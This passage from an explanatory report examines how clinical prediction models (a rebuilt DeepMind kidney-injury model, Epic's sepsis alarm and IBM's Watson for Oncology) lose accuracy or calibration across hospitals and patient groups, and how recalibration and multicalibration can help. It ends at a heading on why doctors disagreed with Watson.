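DeepMind did not release its model, so a team at the University of Michigan rebuilt a version of it. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes this work, which the team first published in 2022. The VA's computers could not efficiently train a large neural network, so the team approximated a simpler DeepMind model made of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether creatinine has risen since admission. Gradient boosting builds the trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. The rebuilt model had 160 trees and used 1,467 predictors, including the patient's sex.

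The team had data on one hospitalization for each of 278,813 veterans, from 118 hospitals, and kept a fifth of these for testing. They also had data on 165,359 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women, and used 60% of those hospitalizations for a second test.

For any kidney injury, the rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.82 among veterans, compared with 0.89 for DeepMind's own tree-based model. The Michigan results are only indirect evidence about Google's system, although Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* treats them as a test of it.

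Stage 1 kidney injury begins when creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level, stage 2 when it doubles, and stage 3 when it triples or reaches 4.0 mg/dL. The table compares women and men at different stages. Its last two columns divide the ECE by the event rate, because an error that would be small for a common event can be large relative to a rare one. For any injury among women veterans, the ECE was 0.43 percentage points. An injury followed within 48 hours for only 2.00% of the predictions for these women, so the error was 22% of the event rate.

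| Test patients and outcome | AUC, women | AUC, men | ECE ÷ event rate, women | ECE ÷ event rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA, any injury | 0.79 | 0.82 | 22% | 6% |
| VA, stage 2 or worse | 0.76 | 0.77 | 29% | 15% |
| VA, stage 3 or worse | 0.71 | 0.84 | 48% | 9% |
| Michigan, any injury | 0.85 | 0.84 | 21% | 15% |
| Michigan, stage 2 or worse | 0.65 | 0.66 | 80% | 60% |
| Michigan, stage 3 or worse | 0.76 | 0.83 | 50% | 22% |

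Among veterans, the model overestimated women's risk of any injury. A model that learned mostly from men could easily err in this direction, since 10.7% of the men and 6.0% of the women developed kidney injury in hospital. Cao suggests this miscalibration may fit with the cases DeepMind's model missed in women. But overestimation alone would trigger more alarms and so miss fewer cases.

The model was also worse at ranking women than men by their risk of severe injury. The AUC for stage 3 injury was 13 points lower for women than for men at the VA, and 6 points lower at Michigan. At Michigan, however, the model ranked women slightly better than men for any injury and equally well for injury that required dialysis.

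The figures for severe injury in women veterans come from very few patients. The team gives a 95% range of 0.65 to 0.77 for the women's AUC, well below the men's 0.84. However, that calculation treats every six-hourly prediction as independent, even though one patient can contribute several. The complete VA data contained only 94 women who reached stage 3 during their stay, with 404 predictions in the 48 hours before they did. The test set had 88 of those predictions, from about 20 women. With 20 independent cases, a standard approximation gives a range of 0.58 to 0.84, which just reaches the men's figure. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two ranges. Having so few cases also inflates the ECE for these women. The Michigan test had about 700 hospital stays in which a woman reached stage 3, so the gap in ranking there is much more certain.

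### Ten more trees

The team then extended the model by keeping its 160 trees and continuing the training on 33,077 Michigan hospitalizations that they had kept out of the test. Half of these were hospitalizations of women. The training stopped after ten more trees.

At Michigan, the AUC for stage 3 rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for women and from 0.83 to 0.89 for men, so the gap narrowed. For stage 2 or worse, the AUC for all patients rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But the extension lowered the AUC for injury requiring dialysis from 0.96 to 0.93.

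Calibration also improved, though usually more for men than for women. For stage 2 or worse, the ECE fell from 0.58 to 0.32 percentage points in men and from 0.60 to 0.43 in women. For stage 3, it fell from 0.10 to 0.05 in men and from 0.16 to 0.14 in women. The extension narrowed the gap between the sexes in how well the model ranked patients by risk, but its predicted probabilities for moderate and severe injury remained less reliable for women.

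When the team ran the extended model on the VA test patients again, the AUC for stage 3 fell from 0.71 to 0.69 in women and from 0.84 to 0.83 in men. Cao concludes that the extension widened the gap between men and women at the VA. The gap did grow by about one point, but with only about 20 severe cases among the women, that is weak evidence of a real change, so it is safer to say that the gap persisted.

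### Why women veterans did not benefit

The most obvious explanation for the original gap is that the training data contained too few women. Gradient boosting reduces the average error over all patients, and women accounted for only 5% of the predictions. The team stopped adding trees when the logarithmic loss improved by less than 0.0005. A change that helped only women would have had to reduce their average loss by about 0.01, twenty times that threshold, to count as an improvement.

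The VA training data included roughly 60 women who reached stage 3, and the extension added about 240 Michigan hospital stays in which women reached that stage. If a general shortage of women had been the whole problem, the added data should have helped women veterans too.

But the new data both contained more women and came from Michigan. The model's predictions also improved for Michigan's men, and for stage 2 or worse they improved almost as much as for the women. Much of the gain therefore probably came from adapting the model to the hospital. Adding ten trees trained only on Michigan's men would have helped separate the two effects, but the team does not report such a test.

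Differences in age, race, chronic kidney disease and heart failure do not appear to explain why the model was worse at ranking women veterans by risk. The women veterans were older on average than the women at Michigan (58 against 55), fewer of them were white (59% against 81%), and far fewer had a record of heart failure (6.5% against 23%). The team repeatedly sampled Michigan's women, with weights, until the group resembled the women veterans in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. If these characteristics explained the poor ranking, the AUC should have dropped to the VA level in the matched group, but it was 0.86 for stage 3, the same as for all women at Michigan.

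This result is evidence against the four matched characteristics as the explanation, but other differences between the patients could still matter. Ages still varied more at Michigan after the averages were matched, and a more varied group is easier to rank by risk. The heart failure figures also came from different periods, the year before admission at the VA and the current stay at Michigan, so equal percentages may not mean the patients were equally ill.

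Cao considers differences in care the more likely explanation. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* suggests that the VA may treat men and women differently, though nobody has tested this directly. For example, VA doctors might order creatinine tests for women less often, or for different reasons. The model's inputs and the recorded outcome would then mean something different for women, which would be a relationship shift that affects only one sex.

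Kidney-injury models can also lose accuracy at new hospitals when both sexes are well represented in the training data. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, trained a model on 153,821 hospitalizations in a health system where 49% of patients were women, then tested it in five other US systems. Its AUC for stage 2 or worse injury ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 across those five systems. Refitting the model on local data often helped, and in one system it raised the AUC for any injury from 0.71 to 0.83. Song and colleagues attribute the losses to risk factors that matter more in some populations than in others.

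Representation may still matter. The Michigan team found no comparable gaps between racial groups and suggests that the high share of Black patients in the VA data, about 20%, could be the reason. Their results also leave open the possibility that more data on women veterans would help. The missing group may have been women treated at the VA, whom Michigan's patients could not represent. More years of VA records would help if the model had too few of these women to learn from, but not if the records leave out whatever distinguishes their care.

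### How overall calibration hides a subgroup

*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published since 2021 and found that only two had formally assessed calibration. A model that is well calibrated overall can still give wrong risk estimates for a small group, such as the rare patients described earlier.

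In an invented example, a model gives a 20% risk to each of 1,000 patients, 940 men and 60 women. The event happens to 180 men and 20 women:

All patients: 200 / 1,000 = 20%

Men: 180 / 940 = 19.1%

Women: 20 / 60 = 33.3%

The predicted total matches the observed total, so the O:E ratio is 1 and the ECE is zero. But the women's predicted risk is 13 percentage points too low, and their O:E ratio is 20 / 12 = 1.67. Calculating the ECE separately for men and women and averaging by group size gives only 0.016, because women are 6% of the patients. With only 20 events, the rule of thumb gives a range of 1.08 to 2.58 for the women's O:E ratio, so the model clearly underestimates their risk, but the size of the error is uncertain.

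### A malnutrition model that treated the sexes differently

Mount Sinai, a group of hospitals in New York, had a similar problem with a model already in daily use. The model, MUST-Plus, estimates each patient's risk of malnutrition from body mass index, length of stay and blood tests, and refers those at high risk to a dietitian. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared its predictions with dietitians' assessments of 49,652 patients from 2021 and 2022, half of them women. The AUC was 0.81, but the model overestimated the risk for both sexes, and more so for women.

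The calibration intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the slope drops out and the intercept alone gives the correct risk:

Women: e^−1.49 / (1 + e^−1.49) = 18%

Men: e^−0.88 / (1 + e^−0.88) = 29%

A 50% on the screen therefore meant quite different risks for women and men. The difference by race was much smaller, at 26% for Black patients and 24% for white patients. Liou and colleagues had expected no difference by sex and did not establish the cause. Haemoglobin and creatinine, two of the model's inputs, are normally lower in women, and the model may have counted these low values as signs of malnutrition.

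Logistic recalibration removed most of the error. In 17,278 patients from 2023, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 24 percentage points to 1 in women and from 15 to 2 in men. The difference between the men's and women's intercepts fell from 0.61 to 0.11. This suggests men and women received separate corrections, because a shared one would have moved both intercepts by about the same amount.

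However, recalibration lowered the predicted risks, so fewer patients reached the alarm threshold and the model flagged far fewer of the malnourished ones. Its sensitivity, the share of malnourished patients it flagged, fell from 75% to 35% overall and was only 27% in women. Of all the patients it flagged, 60% were malnourished, up from 47%.

Lowering the threshold can catch the missed cases again, because this kind of correction keeps the ranking within each sex. An old threshold of 50%, for example, would now correspond to 18% for women and 29% for men. Choosing 25% for everyone would flag fewer women and more men than before, but it would treat patients with the same risk alike. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to reset its threshold at the same time.

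### Multicalibration

Correcting a model separately for men and women is simple because the two groups do not overlap. But patients also differ in age, race and type of insurance, and MUST-Plus was miscalibrated by insurance type too. Correcting every combination separately would soon produce groups of only a few people.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Multicalibration* (2018). An analyst first lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, and chooses a tolerance, α. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group S and every predicted risk v,

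|observed share with the event among members of S given v − v| ≤ α

The formal definition ignores a small fraction of each group, since some predicted risks will have too few members to check. The correction algorithm works as follows:

1. Round the predictions to a limited number of levels, such as 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each group and level with enough patients, compare the average prediction with the observed share.
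3. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to the prediction of every patient in that group at that level.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no difference exceeds α.

Suppose an analyst applies this algorithm to the invented example with a tolerance of five percentage points and three groups: everyone, men and women. The prediction is exactly right for everyone and 0.9 points too high for men, which is within the tolerance. For women it is 13.3 points too low, so the algorithm raises their predicted risk to 33.3%. The predicted total rises from 200 events to 208, which is still within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

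When groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one can make them less accurate for another. For example, raising the predicted risk for all women also raises the average prediction for people over 70, so the algorithm has to check that group again. The number of corrections is limited because each one lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. The reduction is the share of patients affected times the square of the gap, which here is 0.06 × 0.133², or about 0.001.

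A multicalibrated model's predictions also stay closer to the true rate when the mix of patients changes. If half of the patients in the invented example were women, 26% of all patients would have the event. The original model would still predict 20%, while the corrected one would predict 27%. This requires a woman's risk to be the same where the model is corrected and where it is used. If the VA treats women differently, a model that is multicalibrated on Michigan's patients could still be wrong for women veterans.

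Multicalibration does not fix poor ranking either. If the model assigns the same 20% risk to a wowho will develop severe kidney injury and to one who will not, a correction for all women at that level changes both predictions by the same amount. Distinguishing between them requires better predictors or more informative groups.

Evidence on how much the method helps is mixed. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied it to two established models, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures, each in more than a million Israeli patients. Both models were well calibrated overall but not for many subgroups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and similar characteristics. The correction reduced variation in calibration between subgroups by more than 90%.

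Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found less benefit in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, which compares many kinds of model on tables, images and text. Models with good overall calibration were usually close to multicalibrated already, and ordinary recalibration sometimes worked as well as the multicalibration algorithm. The algorithm was most useful for models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. The two results may differ because the Israeli researchers applied existing models to a new population, while Hansen, Devic and colleagues mostly tested models on data similar to their training data. If so, multicalibration is most worthwhile when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere.

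The method needs outcomes from every group it is meant to protect. To estimate a 20% risk to within five percentage points, an analyst needs about 250 patients from the group at that level of predicted risk. If women are 6% of patients, the analyst needs about 4,100 patients of both sexes at that level, or roughly 40,000 for ten equally common levels. Repeated checks on the same outcomes also start to fit noise, so the analyst needs further data to confirm the result. A year of records from 118 hospitals contained 94 cases of severe kidney injury in women veterans. That is enough to estimate a single correction for all of these women to within about 22%, but far too few to correct ten levels of risk separately.

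## A sepsis alarm installed in hundreds of US hospitals

Most US hospitals that use prediction models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic health records, so one model can reach very different groups of patients within a few years. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used records software from Epic Systems. The company released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

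Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic's model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital has chosen. The first version was a regression model, like EuroSCORE. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

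### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the score on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, so it caught 843:

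Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged): 843 / 2,552 = 33%

Precision (share of flagged patients with sepsis): 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The team also found that the score was poorly calibrated, which matters if doctors read it as a percentage. Epic encouraged that reading in its description of the tool. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that the tool indicates "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis".

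Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said their low cut-off suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic argued that even so, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

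The choice of cut-off cannot explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers every possible cut-off. Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have caught even fewer cases. The 183 patients were those the model flagged who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 it flagged. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because refitting the model's weights to local patients can improve its ranking of patients as well as its calibration.

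The value of a weak model depends on what it replaces. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its model caught more cases than SIRS, an older checklist of signs such as fever and a fast pulse, and alerted staff to 27% fewer patients. Epic did this analysis itself, but the comparison is the relevant one for a hospital that relies on the checklist.

### What counts as sepsis

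Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the US health authorities. Singh thought Epic had measured something less useful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

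Billing codes are a poor training label for a sepsis model that other hospitals will use, because departments and hospitals bill differently. The model learns which patients get the code as well as which patients have sepsis. At a hospital with different billing habits, a patient with the same illness has a different chance of being coded as a sepsis case, which is a relationship shift. Patients whose sepsis doctors missed are also labeled as not having it, so the model learns to give similar patients low scores.

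Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the definition of sepsis can matter. They tested the second version of Epic's model against three common definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The hospitals had trained the model on their own records, using the Sepsis-3 definition. The O:E column in the table is calculated for a hypothetical model whose predicted risks add up to exactly the number of Sepsis-3 cases.

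| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | O:E ratio of the imaginary model | AUC of Epic's version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.41 | 0.94 |

A model that predicts the right number of sepsis cases under one definition would thus predict about 2.5 times the actual number under another, with the same patients and scores. The AUC was highest for SEP-1, which the model was not trained on, so a high AUC does not show that the developer and the hospital define sepsis the same way.

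### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders blood cultures, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and antibiotics. The antibiotics raise the patient's score, and the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In a study of old records, the score then seems to have predicted the sepsis, although the doctor suspected it first, a problem researchers call label leakage.

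Leakage can make a model look better where it was built than elsewhere, because doctors' habits differ between hospitals. In an invented example, 7% of patients at the developer's hospital get sepsis. Doctors there order antibiotics early for 80% of these patients and 10% of the others. An order is therefore eight times as common among patients with sepsis, and by Bayes' rule a patient with an order has a 38% risk. At a second hospital, sepsis is equally common, but doctors also give antibiotics to many surgical and cancer patients, so 40% of patients without sepsis have an order. An order is then only twice as common among patients with sepsis, and the true risk for a patient with one is 13%, but the model still displays 38%. The AUC of this single predictor falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

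In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the alarm's first version depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and changed only which scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also dropped all scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

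Part of that last drop occurred because less information is available early in a hospital stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used no orders from doctors. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so having less data perhaps explains more than half of Epic's loss. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects some of the model's inputs encode what clinicians already think, which is consistent with the rest of the loss.

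In a Houston test, the alarms often came too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert in the model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and Ostermayer and colleagues think this difference from the training population probably contributed to the poor result. They do not report the alert's accuracy by race, so this explanation is untested.

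There is better evidence that the severity of patients' other illnesses is a cause. A study of nine US hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the first version of the alarm did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis is probably harder to distinguish from other conditions in such patients.

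### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, as the rebuilt kidney-injury model does, and Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model. Hospitals can fine-tune the new model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

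*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four tuned the new version before switching it on, and kept the old one running in the background so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. At cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

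The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicion. Its AUC fell by just one to three points when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the Sepsis-3 definition when they dropped scores from after the order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. That fall is hard to interpret because precision rose when averaged over all cut-offs, which suggests that this filter also changed the mix of patients.

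Two features of the four-system test make the model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that doctors never treated cannot count as a miss. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a complete blood count, because Epic considers such early scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, so if the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42% of all cases there. The same calculation gives 48% to 54% at the other three systems.

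### Why most of the alarms are false

A model with an AUC of 0.92 can still be wrong in four of every five alarms, because few patients have sepsis. Precision depends on three numbers: the sensitivity, the prevalence, and the specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged. Bayes' rule combines them:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

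At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model's specificity was 83%. Of every 1,000 patients, 41 had sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of them, or about 25. It also flagged 17% of the 959 without sepsis, or about 163. So 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, had sepsis. The table repeats the calculation for each system. The results differ slightly from the reported precision because the published figures are rounded.

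| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision by Bayes' rule | 13% | 25% | 27% | 22% |
| Precision reported | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the alarm's precision was higher at MetroHealth because its specificity was much better there. With Michigan's specificity, only 6% of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis, and Michigan's precision would have reached 39% with MetroHealth's specificity. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a precision of 60% might be a reasonable compromise for such alarms. To reach that precision while still catching 60% of cases, the model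 would need a specificity of about 98.3% at Michigan and 99.3% at MetroHealth.

Wong and colleagues suggest that specificity was better at Emory and MetroHealth because the cases there were easier. Most sepsis at those two sites began in the emergency department, where a patient with a serious infection stands out. At Michigan and Oregon, more of it developed later, in patients who were already very ill.

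Staff also see more false alarms than these percentages imply, because the model recalculates its scores all day, while the percentages count each patient only once, by the first or highest score. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately, only 3% to 5% of the scores above the cut-off came within the 12 hours before sepsis. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

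### What the different cut-offs mean

The cut-offs in the table range from 14 to 37, which could be a sign of bad calibration but does not prove it. The cut-off that catches 60% of cases depends on how high the septic patients' risks are, and these can differ between hospitals even when every prediction is correct.

Suppose two hospitals use the same perfectly calibrated model. The first has 200 patients with a 30% risk of sepsis and 800 with a 5% risk, so 60 cases come from the first group and 40 from the second. A cut-off of 30% catches 60% of all the cases. The second hospital has 400 patients with a 15% risk and 800 with a 5% risk, which also gives 60 and 40 cases. It needs a cut-off of 15% to catch the same share, because its patients' risks are closer together.

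Calibration has to be tested separately, and at Mass General Brigham it was poor. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the expected calibration error was 0.05, or 1.7 times the event rate of 2.9%. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even among patients above the highest cut-offs, fewer than half had sepsis. A doctor who took a score of 90 to mean a 90% risk would be badly overconfident, even though the model had been trained on that health system's own patients.

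The four-system test did not measure how the model performs without tuning, because every site had tuned it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned sites. At Epic's suggested starting cut-off of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The two studies used different patients and scoring methods, so a hospital would have to run both versions on the same patients to find out whether tuning helps.

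In the Boston results, the same cut-off also performed very differently across age groups. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% of cases but flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

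None of these tests measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues discuss one study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If staff had started looking harder for sepsis and recording more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert saved nobody.

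### Who checks

Since results vary this much, each hospital needs to test the model on its own patients, but many do not. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 79% had models from their records supplier, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy with their own health system's data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. A poor independent hospital that buys its model ready-made is therefore among the least likely to test it, though its patients may differ most from those in the training data.

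*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that checks became more thorough between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, which is necessary to notice the kind of drift that affected EuroSCORE. The figures are self-reported, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. A hospital that reported evaluating accuracy may have checked only the AUC.

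Small hospitals could do a basic calibration check. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months. By the rule of thumb for the O:E ratio, that is enough to estimate the ratio to within about 22%. One such hospital alone would need about a year to see that many cases.

After the 2021 test, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open models that hospitals can easily test and switch off. US rules have mostly covered what developers must disclose or submit for review. In January 2024, the health department required suppliers of certified records software to give hospitals information about their predictive tools, including how the tools had been validated. In December 2025, it proposed dropping that requirement. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, said in 2022 guidance that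 software alerting staff to possible sepsis counts as a device. It relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026.

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls under the 2017 medical device regulation, which requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and keep monitoring their products after sale. The EU's 2024 AI Act addresses mismatched training data more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to choose data that take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. This requirement was not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027.

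## Watson for Oncology: treatment advice from one New York hospital used abroad

Watson for Oncology was a treatment adviser that IBM built with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and sold around the world. It gave doctors only a colour, whereas Epic's sepsis alarm gives each patient a score that a hospital can compare with what happens next. IBM said the system was in 230 hospitals and covered 13 cancers, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). It reached China in March 2017, and *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 70 institutions there soon used it.

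### Invented patients and three colours

Hospital staff typed in each patient's details by hand. For breast cancer, the system had a list of 270 attributes, including other illnesses, genetic tests and earlier treatment. It produced a list of treatments in green, yellow and red (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). Green meant "recommended", which was Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System*). Yellow meant "for consideration", an alternative with evidence behind it, and red meant "not recommended". The system also linked to research articles and to the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American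 cancer centres.

In a 2017 investigation republished by KQED, the medical news site STAT found that a couple dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering entered their own recommendations, although IBM said that the advice drew on data from real patients. Many of the training cases were "synthetic", meaning that the doctors had made up the patients. Because invented patients have no outcomes, such cases can teach a system what New York specialists would prescribe, but they provide no basis for estimating how likely the treatment is to work.

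### Agreement with doctors in Asia

Hospitals mostly tested Watson on past patients. They counted how often the treatment their own doctors chose was among Watson's green or yellow options. These doctors were often a team of specialists called a tumour board. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson, nearly all from Asia. The table shows some of the main results.

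| Country and cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast, first comparison | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| India, breast, after a second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| South Korea, colon | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42% | 66% |
| China, stomach | 235 | 43% | 55% |

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reported about 80% agreement in a study of 590 patients in Thailand with nine kinds of cancer. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* and found that 53% of treatments matched a green option. Agreement can vary widely by type of cancer. One Chinese study found agreement in 23 of 24 ovarian cancers but only 5 of 42 stomach cancers.

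The best-known agreement rate, 93%, comes from Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*. Four of its eleven authors were current or former IBM employees. The tumour board in Bangalore had treated the patients between 2014 and 2016, and Watson assessed the same cases in 2016. To allow for new drugs and guidelines, the board then reconsidered every case in which it had disagreed with Watson, and about three-quarters of the disagreements disappeared.

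Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson. It might have changed its mind about some of those too. Coiera therefore trusts only the first comparison, which found 73% agreement, and notes that the board and Watson agreed on a green option in just 46% of cases. Agreement on a yellow option is weaker evidence because nobody reported how many yellow options there were. If doctors choose evenly among five reasonable treatments and a program lists any three of them, the doctors' choice will be on the list 60% of the time by chance.

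Some agreement rates also leave out patients for whom Watson had no advice. Liu and colleagues began with 182 lung cancer patients, but the system could not process 33. Watson offered a matching treatment to 98 patients, which is 66% of those it could process and 54% of all.

### Why the doctors disagreed

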